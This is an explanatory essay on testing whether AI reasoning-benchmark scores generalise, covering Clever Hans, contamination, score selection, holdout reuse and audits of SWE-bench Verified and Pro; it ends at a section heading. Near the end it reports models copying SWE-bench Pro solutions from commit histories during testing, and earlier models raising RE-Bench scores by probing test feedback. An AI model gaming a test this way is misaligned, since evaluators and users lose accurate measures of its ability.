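# Apparent and transferable reasoning: how evaluators test whether AI benchmark scores generalise

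## What a reasoning benchmark score is taken to show

A reasoning benchmark is a set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to estimate how well an AI system reasons. Developers publish scores with their new models, and readers usually take the scores as evidence of how well the models will do on problems outside the benchmark. That inference needs separate evidence, and evaluators have devised several kinds of test to provide it. The same problem arose before computers existed, and its best-known example comes from animal psychology.

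Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin whose owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had taught him to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to add, read, name musical notes and work out days of the week. Thousands of people watched him, including professional horse trainers, and nobody found a signal. He even answered strangers when von Osten was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans in the autumn of 1904 and published his findings in 1907. He alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did, so that tiredness or distraction could not explain the difference. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), the English edition of his account, reports that Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst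 each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so neither knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right this way, and 29 of 31 when they repeated the problems knowing the sums.

Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He was responding to questioners' unintentional head movements. They leaned forward very slightly after asking the question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, and he stopped.

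Hans did give the right answers, but people drew the wrong conclusion about his ability. Replacing von Osten with a stranger had looked like a strict test, yet the stranger also knew the answers, so the cue was still present.

### Benchmarks and harnesses

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models, the systems behind current chatbots. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer primary-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. The problems, or test items, are a sample of the many that could have been written, and the sample can be unrepresentative. For example, examiners who write for students without calculators choose convenient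 numbers, so a model's score on their problems is a poor guide to how it handles large numbers.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines two kinds of harness. An evaluation harness runs a test by passing the items to the model, recording and grading its output, and adding up the results. An agent harness, or scaffold, is software that lets a model act over many steps by giving it prompts, memory and tools and carrying out the actions it chooses. An agent's score therefore measures the model and its harness together. GSM8K has a small version of this problem, because its creators gave their model a calculator to keep arithmetic slips from counting as reasoning failures. Bean and colleagues would rather have the calculation built into the benchmark, since two laboratories with different setups may otherwise get different scores for the same model.

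The boundary between model and harness also moves, because developers can build a harness technique into a model. In chain of thought, for example, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which often helps on problems that need several steps. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), this technique began in 2022 as a third-party harness around OpenAI's GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. The foundation maintains the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks. The series began in 2019 with puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Harder puzzles in the same format followed in 2025. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting.

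### Planning as a test of reasoning

Much of the evidence on transfer comes from planning, which in the technical sense means finding a sequence of actions, called a plan, that leads from a starting state to a goal. Researchers write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), using a domain file and a task file. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) explain the two files with a delivery problem in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The domain file defines the kinds of object, the relations that can hold between them and the available actions. In the delivery problem, trucks can carry packages and drive between connected cities. The task file lists the particular objects, the starting state (such as a package being in Paris) and the goal (such as that package being in London).

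Blocksworld is a standard planning domain with very few rules. A hand moves blocks one at a time, and it has four actions: it can pick a block up from the table, put one down on the table, stack one on another block, or unstack one. Each action has preconditions. To pick up a block, for instance, the hand must be empty, the block must be on the table, and nothing may be on top of it. Suppose that block C sits on block A, that A and B stand on the table, and that the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions solve it:

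| Step | Action | What must hold first | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, nothing is on C, hand empty | Hand holds C; A and B on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | Hand holds C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table, nothing is on B, hand empty | Hand holds B; A and C on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B, nothing is on C | B on C; A on the table |
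| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table, nothing is on A, hand empty | Hand holds A; B on C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A, nothing is on B | A on B, B on C |

Even on this small problem, a solver that takes the goals in the order given has to undo some of its work. It can put A on B in four actions, but the hand then cannot lift B until it has taken A off again.

A validator is a program that runs a plan against the two files. The validator in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) parses the syntax of each action, checks the action's preconditions in the current state, and then checks that the final state meets the goal. If a model left out step 2 above, the plan would fail at step 3, because the hand would still be holding C. The usual validator is VAL. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) used it to compute a valid plan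 rate, the share of generated plans that pass. There is no partial credit for a plan that fails any check. Evaluators do not have to compare plans with a reference answer, because any plan that passes counts, even if nobody had thought of it.

Developers can also train a model on a checker's results. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. Belcamino and colleagues gave a reward of 1.0 for a valid plan that reached the goal, 0.1 for one that ran but missed the goal, −0.1 for one that broke a precondition, and 0 for one with faulty syntax.

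Corrêa and colleagues consider planning an ideal testbed for reasoning, partly because answers can be checked automatically and tasks can range widely in difficulty. An older, commonly used set of Blocksworld tasks stops at five blocks, while theirs goes up to 477. They also argue that the available domains are so varied that strong performance is a sign of genuine reasoning, not just memorisation. This seems reasonable for a system new to the domains, but how far it holds for one that has practised on them depends on what the practice covered.

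### What the system has met before

A model learns from the data in its training set, and evaluators score it on the items in a test set. Contamination occurs when the training set contains test items or close copies of them. If somebody posted the three-block problem above online with its solution, and a developer later trained a model on that page, the model might reproduce the six steps without working them out.

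The usual precaution is to test on held-out items, which are problems of a familiar kind that the system has not seen. For a model trained on thousands of Blocksworld tasks, a new arrangement of blocks is a held-out item. A held-out domain is a whole kind of problem, with its own rules, that developers have kept out of training and development. For the same model, this could be loading cars onto a ferry. The domain file still supplies the rules, so a system that can plan from a description has the information it needs. Results on held-out items and held-out domains can differ greatly. The small model that Belcamino and colleagues trained on ten domains produced valid plans for 82.9% of held-out items and 0% of the problems in two held-out domains.

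In the classical sense, a model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples instead of principles that carry over to new ones. Benchmark overfitting covers any gain that comes from a benchmark's particular items, format or harness and does not carry over beyond that benchmark. For example, if the longest option in a multiple-choice benchmark is usually correct, a model that learns to choose the longest option will score higher without getting better at anything else.

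This can happen without any leak of test items. Bean and colleagues observe that when many researchers work to improve on the same benchmark, the techniques that survive are the ones that suit it, which has much the same effect as contamination. Fodor's sceptical essay on benchmarks, *Line Goes Up?* (2025), compares this with coaching for IQ tests. Practising parts of a test raises a person's score on them but makes the test a worse predictor of how that person will do on other tasks. Fodor expects the effect to be stronger in language models, because developers can adapt a model to a task far more thoroughly than a tutor can prepare a student.

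### From the score to the claim

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test result is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. By this standard, a benchmark score supports a claim about reasoning only to the extent that the claim predicts success outside the conditions that produced the score. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity for their benchmark.

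How well a score supports a claim depends on what the claim implies. The 82.9% supports the claim "This model produces valid plans in these ten domains" well, since that implies only success on new items from those domains, but it gives almost no support to "This model can plan", which implies at least some success in an eleventh. Likewise, "Hans can add" implied that he would add correctly in front of a questioner who did not know the sum.

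Evaluators can run a further check on existing scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as a construct, a quantity that, unlike height, cannot be measured directly. If mathematical reasoning is a distinct ability, models' scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with their scores on geography questions. If they do not, the scores may reflect only a general facility with benchmarks, and there is little evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

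Apparent reasoning is performance that looks like reasoning on one benchmark, when nobody has yet checked whether it carries over to other conditions. Transferable reasoning is problem-solving ability that still works when the domain, wording or test setup changes. Apparent reasoning may turn out to be transferable when it is tested.

Evaluators can test whether a system's performance transfers by changing the conditions, running the system again and counting the successes. It is harder to determine whether the system is really reasoning, because people who ask this usually want to know how it arrived at its answers, and they do not all agree on which processes count as reasoning. Fodor raises this about FrontierMath, a benchmark of new and difficult mathematics problems. All its answers are numbers, so the score does not depend on how the model reached them, and a problem that demands deep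 insight from a person may not demand it from a model.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her keynote at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference. Her group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other models a simpler version of the ARC puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models' other rules were either wrong or fitted the examples without capturing the concept the designers intended. This suggests that the models reached some right answers in unintended ways, but the evidence is indirect because the rule a model states may not describe the computation that produced the grid.

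Pfungst was more confident that behaviour could settle the matter. If Hans had answered correctly when the questioner did not know the answer, he wrote, only a rational process could have explained it. One of his own series of trials gives reason for more caution. He asked Hans for the day of the week of 14 dates, and Hans got four right. The horse's keeper was present and happened to know the days for those four dates, so the trials had ruled out help from the questioner but not from the keeper.

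## How a score can rise without transferable reasoning, and what a control can rule out

A benchmark score can rise in five ways without any gain in transferable reasoning. Test items can leak into the training data. The items can contain cues that correlate with the right answer. Developers can train a model on so many similar tasks that it has little left to work out. They can try many configurations and report the best result. They can also write their own knowledge of the tasks into the harness. A control that rules out one of these causes may leave another in place, just as testing the horse Clever Hans without his keeper ruled out cues from the keeper but not from other questioners.

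### Leaked items, cues and lookalike tasks

Developers gather training text from the web, so a benchmark's items can leak into it unintentionally. Fodor cites a study which found that OpenAI's GPT-4 had learned five of seven public machine-learning datasets well enough to generate accurate samples from them. Training on a benchmark's items can also raise a model's score without the model memorising any answers, because it learns regularities of that benchmark.

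Gains from recall disappear on items the model has not seen, but gains from cues may persist. A cue is a feature that accompanies the right answer in a benchmark without being what makes it right. For example, Fodor describes an analysis of BERT models, an early family of language models, on tests that ask whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The models relied mostly on superficial features, such as the words "all" and "some" in the premises, and their performance broke down on problems where these features were no help. If the same people had written more test items, the new items would probably have contained the same cues, just as strangers gave Hans the same cue as his owner did.

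Training on lookalike tasks can raise a benchmark score even when the test items stay secret. ARC Prize Foundation describes a simple method for puzzles whose answers a program can check. The developer asks a model to invent and solve more puzzles of the same kind, keeps the solutions that pass the check, trains the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeats. If this produces millions of puzzles that cover the range of possible puzzles densely enough, most secret test items will closely resemble one of them, and the model will need little or no adaptation to solve them. The foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Part of its evidence is that a Gemini 3 model used the benchmark's colour code when the prompt had not mentioned it. Such practice may also build an ability that carries over to other tasks, but the score on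 the practised benchmark cannot show whether it has.

### Choosing the best of many scores

Suppose a developer tries 20 configurations of a system, with different prompts or settings, on a benchmark of 100 items. Each configuration has a 50% chance of solving any given item, so their scores differ only by luck. The standard error of each score, its typical distance from 50%, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If the configurations succeed and fail independently of one another, the best of the 20 will on average score about 1.87 standard errors above 50%, which is 50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59%. Its expected score on new items is still 50%.

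This happens because the best score stays low only if all 20 scores do. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) gives the general rule that if one score has probability *p* of staying below some level, the best of *m* independent scores has probability *p*^*m* of staying below it. A single configuration has about a 96% chance of scoring below 59%, but all 20 score below 59% only about 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases, the developer can report a score of 59% or more for a system that really solves half the items.

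The best score rises slowly as more configurations are tried. The best of 1,000 typically scores about 3.1 standard errors above the average, which here means between 65% and 66%. Adding test items reduces this inflation considerably. With 10,000 items, the standard error is only 0.5 points, and the best of 20 configurations should score just under 51%.

Sometimes the system being tested selects solutions by their scores. In RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning assignments, people and models could submit preliminary solutions and see their scores on a test set. Fodor notes that people could make little use of this feedback within the eight-hour limit, while models could raise their scores by quickly trying many slightly different solutions.

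The 59% is an overestimate if the configurations tend to solve the same items. If all 20 succeed and fail on the same items, their scores are identical and choosing the best gives no advantage. If any two configurations instead agree on 85% of items, with both right or both wrong, and each has a success rate of 50%, their correlation is 0.7. Only the luck they do not share can separate their scores. Its standard error is 5 × √(1 − 0.7) ≈ 2.7 points, so the best of 20 should score about 55%. Shared luck can still move all 20 scores up or down together.

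Real systems can be this similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark in which models label photographs. On average, two classifiers agreed in this sense on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. The researchers could guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many models on the same test set by taking this similarity into account.

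### Reusing a test set

These calculations assume the developer chose all the configurations in advance. In practice, people look at one score before deciding what to try next, which can inflate the final score more. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this on a competition leaderboard where each entry is a list of yes-or-no answers. An attacker submits many random lists, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on every item. The kept lists are right slightly more often than chance on the scored items, and the vote combines these small advantages. In their simulation, the final list had an inflated score on the 4,000 items behind the leaderboard but was right only about half the time on the other 8,000.

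When a developer chooses each new configuration in response to earlier scores, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of attempts. When the developer fixes the configurations in advance, it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 20 attempts to 2,000 therefore multiplies the worst-case error by 10 in the first case and by about 1.6 in the second.

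Ordinary analysis can have a similar effect without any attack. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst working with 10,000 random variables and random labels, so no classifier could truly beat 50%. The analyst picked 500 variables that correlated with the labels in both the training data and a holdout set (data put aside for checking). A classifier built from those variables scored over 63% on the same holdout set.

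Adaptive data analysis, the field that studies this problem, offers ways to reuse a test set more safely by revealing less about it. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the holdout score with random noise added. This prevented the overfitting in the experiment with random labels. Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism displays a participant's best score and replaces it only when a new entry beats it by a clear margin, so the participant can't use small chance gains to guide later entries.

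These guarantees still depend on having enough items. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that can severely overfit the Ladder when the test set is small, because each new best score reveals something about the hidden answers. Halving the Ladder's error bound takes roughly eight times as many items, or fewer than six times as many with the randomised version in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017).

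Overfitting in real competitions seems to have been much milder than the worst case. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the public rankings of more than 100 Kaggle competitions with the final rankings, which came from a separate test set that the organisers used only once. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This may be partly because the models were similar to one another. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, which is that people who only check whether a new entry scores well above their previous best are in effect already using the Ladder.

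This is reassuring about selection, but not about the other routes. A well-protected test set accurately estimates performance on items from the same source, so a system that exploits cues in that source will keep its score. Language models add a further difficulty because they train on huge crawls of the web, and evaluators do not know what a model has already seen. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* compares this to an exam in which a worse student may beat a better one by cramming. It proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

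### Human knowledge and degrees of generalisation

A developer's own understanding of the tasks can also raise a score. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that in such cases the developers solve the test problems themselves, by working out the abstract solution and writing it into the code. With a language model, developers can put the same knowledge into the harness, as a prompt that explains which strategies work or as a tool that suits the tasks. In an extreme case, the ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3's public games by replaying human players' moves.

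Chollet's general point is that developers can "buy" skill at a known task, either with built-in knowledge or with training data, so skill alone does not show how well a system copes with novelty. He distinguishes four degrees of generalisation:

- **None.** The system faces no uncertainty, like a tic-tac-toe program that has worked through every possible game.
- **Local.** The system handles new examples of a familiar kind after dense practice, like a classifier that sorts new pictures of cats and dogs.
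- **Broad.** The system handles a wide category of related tasks, including situations that its creators could not have foreseen. One of Chollet's examples is a robot that can enter any kitchen and make coffee.
- **Extreme.** The system handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything it has met before. In 2019 Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly other intelligent species.

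Success on held-out items is evidence of local generalisation. Success on a held-out domain requires broader generalisation, but how much broader depends on the domain. For example, a domain in which cranes stack crates might be little more than Blocksworld with new names.

It also matters whether the developer has seen the task before. Chollet calls generalisation system-centric if the situation is new to the system, and developer-aware if it is also new to the developer. Suppose a model has never trained on ferry-loading problems, but its developer has studied them and put a loading strategy in the prompt. The developer then deserves some of the credit for a high score. For the same reason, Chollet does not think adding more tasks to a benchmark makes it a test of flexibility if developers know all the tasks in advance and can prepare for each.

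### A control as a likelihood ratio

To judge how much a good result supports a claim, an evaluator needs to know how likely the same result would be if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the claim is true) / P(result, if the claim is false)

By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the claim after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the result looks. When the questioner knew the answer, Hans's correct responses had a ratio close to 1, because a horse that could read numbers and a horse that watched for cues would both have answered correctly.

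Kamitani and Shirakawa give an example from neuroscience, with illustrative numbers, in which a program uses a person's brain activity to reconstruct the picture the person is looking at. If judges ask only whether the reconstruction looks realistic, a genuine one might pass 95% of the time. A spurious one, whose appearance comes from an image generator and not from the brain data, might pass 90% of the time. The ratio of these pass rates is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. A harder test is to use the reconstruction to pick out the true picture from 100 candidates. If a genuine reconstruction succeeds 90% of the time and a spurious one succeeds at the chance rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90.

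The 1% is an assumption until researchers measure it with a negative control, such as shuffling the brain recordings so that they no longer match the pictures. If accuracy then falls to 1%, the ratio of 90 is correct. If it falls only to 30%, perhaps because the program's typical output happens to resemble the true pictures more than the other candidates, the ratio is 3. Somebody who gave the claim a 10% chance beforehand would raise that to 91% with a ratio of 90, but only to 25% with a ratio of 3.

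Selective reporting also lowers the ratio. If researchers run 20 independent analyses and report any success, chance alone will produce at least one success about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99^20), and the ratio drops from 90 to about 5. Kamitani and Shirakawa conclude that a control has to repeat the whole procedure, including the rule for choosing what to report. A control that only switches off the generator would miss this effect.

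Repeating the test adds evidence only to the extent that the trials are independent. Two independent successes, each with a ratio of 90, give a combined ratio of 8,100. But trials that share a model, a shortcut or a leak tend to succeed together. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's simplest model, if the correlation between trials is 0.1, then 1,000 trials provide only about as much information as 10 independent ones.

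### Why a failed test is also ambiguous

The claim that a model can plan predicts a high score only if other assumptions also hold, for example that the instructions are clear, the model has enough room to write out its answer, and the items have solutions. If the model fails, this shows only that the claim or at least one of the assumptions is false. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

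Any of these assumptions can be wrong. If the shortest plan for a task has 1,000 actions and the harness cuts the output off after 800, no model can pass. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Fodor cites an analysis that found wrong labels on 30% of a Google dataset on emotions, so a system that judged every item correctly would have lost marks on those items.

A model's failure is weaker evidence that it is incapable when the test itself may be faulty. Suppose that, on a working test, a capable model fails an item 10% of the time and an incapable one 99% of the time. A failure is then about 10 times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one. If there is also a 20% chance that the test has a fault that makes every model fail, a capable model fails 28% of the time (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2) and an incapable one still fails about 99% of the time, so the ratio drops to about 3.5.

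Evaluators can reduce these doubts with positive controls. ARC Prize Foundation had ten people try each candidate game for ARC-AGI-3 and considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them, working independently, completed every level on first sight. This shows that people can solve the games without instructions, but not that the input format suits a language model. On the format, the foundation notes that a model that failed one game unaided could solve it through the same interface with a hand-built harness. In planning, a conventional planner can serve as a positive control. If the validator accepts its plan, evaluators know that the task can be passed, and they can tell from the plan's length whether a model would have room to write it out.

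A negative control whose score falls to chance needs a similar check, because the change meant to remove the ability may have broken something else, such as the answer format the scoring program expects.

### Which tests address which routes

No single test rules out all five routes. The table shows what a good result can rule out if the test itself works. In a negative control, the evaluator removes what reasoning would need, and a good result is that success falls to chance.

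| Test design | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New items of the same kind, scored once | Leaked items; selection by score on the old items | Cues that the new items share; lookalike training; human knowledge in the harness |
| The same problems with altered names, numbers or wording | Recall of the original text; cues in the features that changed | Cues in the features that stayed the same; lookalike training that included such changes; human knowledge that still applies |
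| A held-out domain | Leaked items, lookalike training and cues specific to the familiar domains, provided that the new domain is absent from training | Cues common to all the domains; human knowledge, if the developer knew the new domain; selection, if the developer tried several configurations on it |
| A negative control | Any route that would still produce success in the control condition | Any route that the control disables along with the claimed ability |
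| The same model in a general-purpose harness | Human knowledge of the tasks in the original harness | Leaked items, cues and lookalike training, all of which act through the model |
| Configuration and pass criteria fixed before the run | Selection by score in that run | Leaked items, cues, lookalike training and human knowledge in the harness |

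## Released models on new test items and on other benchmarks

Evaluators can learn a good deal about a released model without retraining it, by giving it new items of a familiar kind or comparing its scores on different benchmarks. They don't control what the model trained on, so this evidence is observational. A lower score on new items may mean that the old score was inflated or that the new items are harder.

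### New versions of old tests

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs for most of a decade. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this had inflated the scores. The researchers collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Each point gained on the old photographs went with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. If developers had overfitted the old photographs by trial and error, later classifiers should have gained less on the new set than on the old. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

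Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the drop to a subtle error in matching the two sets. Recht's team had asked several people whether each photograph fitted its label, and matched old and new photographs on the share who said yes. Because so few people judged each photograph, that share was a noisy estimate, and some photographs got into the new set partly by luck. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop.

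In 2024, Zhang, Da and colleagues applied the same idea to language models with GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new primary-school word problems in the style of GSM8K. The first version of their paper reported drops of up to 13 points, and a later version reduced this to 8. The Phi and Mistral families showed the clearest signs of overfitting, while the scores of leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, barely dropped. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own text tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation.

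If the new problems had been much harder, the leading models should have dropped too, unless they were so good at this level that a little extra difficulty made no difference to them. Their small drops are therefore good evidence that their GSM8K scores were mostly sound, but weaker evidence about why the other models did worse. (GSM-Symbolic avoids writing new problems by altering names and numbers in the existing ones.)

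### Checking that the new set matches the old one

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, developed a way to check the match before interpreting the gap. They call the new set a retro-holdout, because it does the job of a holdout set but people write it after the benchmark has come out. The method has five steps:

1. Writers pick an old item at random and model a new one on it, keeping the topic and sentence structure similar. They do not use language models for this.
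2. Evaluators give both sets to models whose training ended before the benchmark's release. These models cannot have learned from the benchmark, so they should do equally well on both sets.
3. Evaluators run three further tests for differences. A classifier tries to tell old items from new ones, people try to pick the new item out of three, and a statistical test compares how similar in meaning the items within each set are.
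4. If any of the four tests finds a difference at the 5% significance level, the writers revise the new items and the testing starts again.
5. Once the new set passes, evaluators run current models on both sets and read any gap beyond chance as inflation.

The last step assumes that a model uninfluenced by the public items should get the same score, within statistical error, on two samples from the same source. Inflation in this sense includes the effects of indirect influence, such as a developer choosing between versions of a model by their benchmark scores.

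Haimes and colleagues tried the method on part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Their classifier distinguished old questions from new ones with 53.7% accuracy (chance is 50%), and 23 people picked out the new item 31.3% of the time (chance is 33.3%). Of the 20 models they tested, some scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they found inflated scores in leading commercial models as well as in open ones.

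These gaps did not increase with the amount of text the models could recall. In an earlier study, researchers hid one wrong answer in each TruthfulQA question and asked models to restore it. GPT-3.5 reproduced the exact wording 10% of the time, GPT-4 12% and Mistral 7B 15%, which is the reverse of their order by inflation. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a test for verbatim recall may be a poor measure of how much a score is inflated.

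The difficulty test is a weakness of the method. The comparison had an uncertainty of 7 to 8 points for two of the three older models, nearly as large as Mistral's gap, and under 3 points for the third. Older models are also weaker, and a difference in difficulty that affects a strong model's score may not affect a weak one's. Haimes and colleagues compare this to giving a young child two mathematics papers that differ only in their advanced questions. They tried to reduce the problem by giving the older models worked examples and more than one guess.

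They also ran their checks on the 50 GSM1k problems that were public at the time. The classifier distinguished these from GSM8K problems slightly better than chance, so a difference between the questions may explain part of the GSM1k drops.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard measure of coding ability for new models. It contains 500 real bug fixes from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to pass hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and filtered out faulty ones. Epoch AI, a research group, describes it as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects, so even an uncontaminated score would be weak evidence of how well a model handles unfamiliar code.

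Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, looked for signs that models already knew the material. They gave models a bug report and the project's name, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. Models named a correct file for up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but only up to 53% of tasks from other repositories. Those repositories included NumPy and PyTorch, which have also been public and popular for years, so general exposure to open-source code does not easily explain the difference. However, finding the file is only part of fixing a bug, so the 23-point difference does not measure how much prior knowledge affects benchmark scores.

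Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured the effect on the score itself by disguising the projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files, functions and classes, changed the order of definitions, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. For example, the class QuerySet could become LedgerSuite. A translation layer converted the new names back before running the model's commands, so the underlying software stayed the same.

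| Model | Tasks | Solved, original | Solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | The 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 110 tasks created after the model's release | 17.3% | 17.3% |

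Renaming had the largest effect. When Chen and colleagues used it alone, it lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the bug report lowered scores by at most 2 points.

Misleading names might slow down any programmer, even one who had never seen the project. The last row of the table tests this, since GPT-5.4-mini could not have seen those tasks and solved no fewer of them when the names changed. But it solved only 19 of the 110 tasks (17.3%). If the disguise had reduced its successes by the same fraction as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. The number of actions is more convincing evidence. With the disguise, GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions per task on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% more on the newer tasks.

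OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and its article *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one reason. The company had GPT-5 prompt other models for up to 15 turns per task to elicit anything they had memorised about it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number.

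The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. These make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

The two faults make each other worse. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report. A model that fixes the bug in its own way therefore fails, but one that remembers the original fix can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the bug report did not specify, along with the approximate version of Django that introduced it. A human developer who knew Django well might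 have remembered this too, so it can be hard to separate expertise in a project from contamination.

*BenchChecker* (2026) estimated how far the scores would fall without these faults. It left out the items it had identified as contaminated and recalculated the scores of ten leading systems. The scores fell by up to 11.8% of their value, which would take a score of 75% down to about 66%. On tasks that need one to four hours of work, all ten fell by more than 20%. The paper takes this to mean that models rely more on memory when bugs are hard. That is plausible, but leaving out items also changes the mix of problems, and the contaminated ones may have been easier for other reasons.

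In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues looked for tests that were too lenient, wrote stricter ones, and ran them on 11,041 fixes from 30 leading systems. The stricter tests rejected 19.78% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

Most of the score remains after each of these corrections, so the corrections do not suggest that models were merely reproducing memorised fixes. But the errors are larger than the differences between leading models, which makes the benchmark a poor way to rank them or to track recent progress.

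OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 of its problems. Many tests barely checked the feature the model had to build, and in one case a model could pass only by getting the logic backwards. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark itself and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. It withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent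 of popular AI coding test is broken*. Keeping the tasks out of training data would not have prevented the copying, since the models found the answers during the test.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7, describes screening SWE-bench problems for signs of memorisation and excluding flagged problems from its headline scores. OpenAI has called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. One example is *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which uses tasks that experts wrote for unfamiliar codebases.

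### Secret items that resemble public ones

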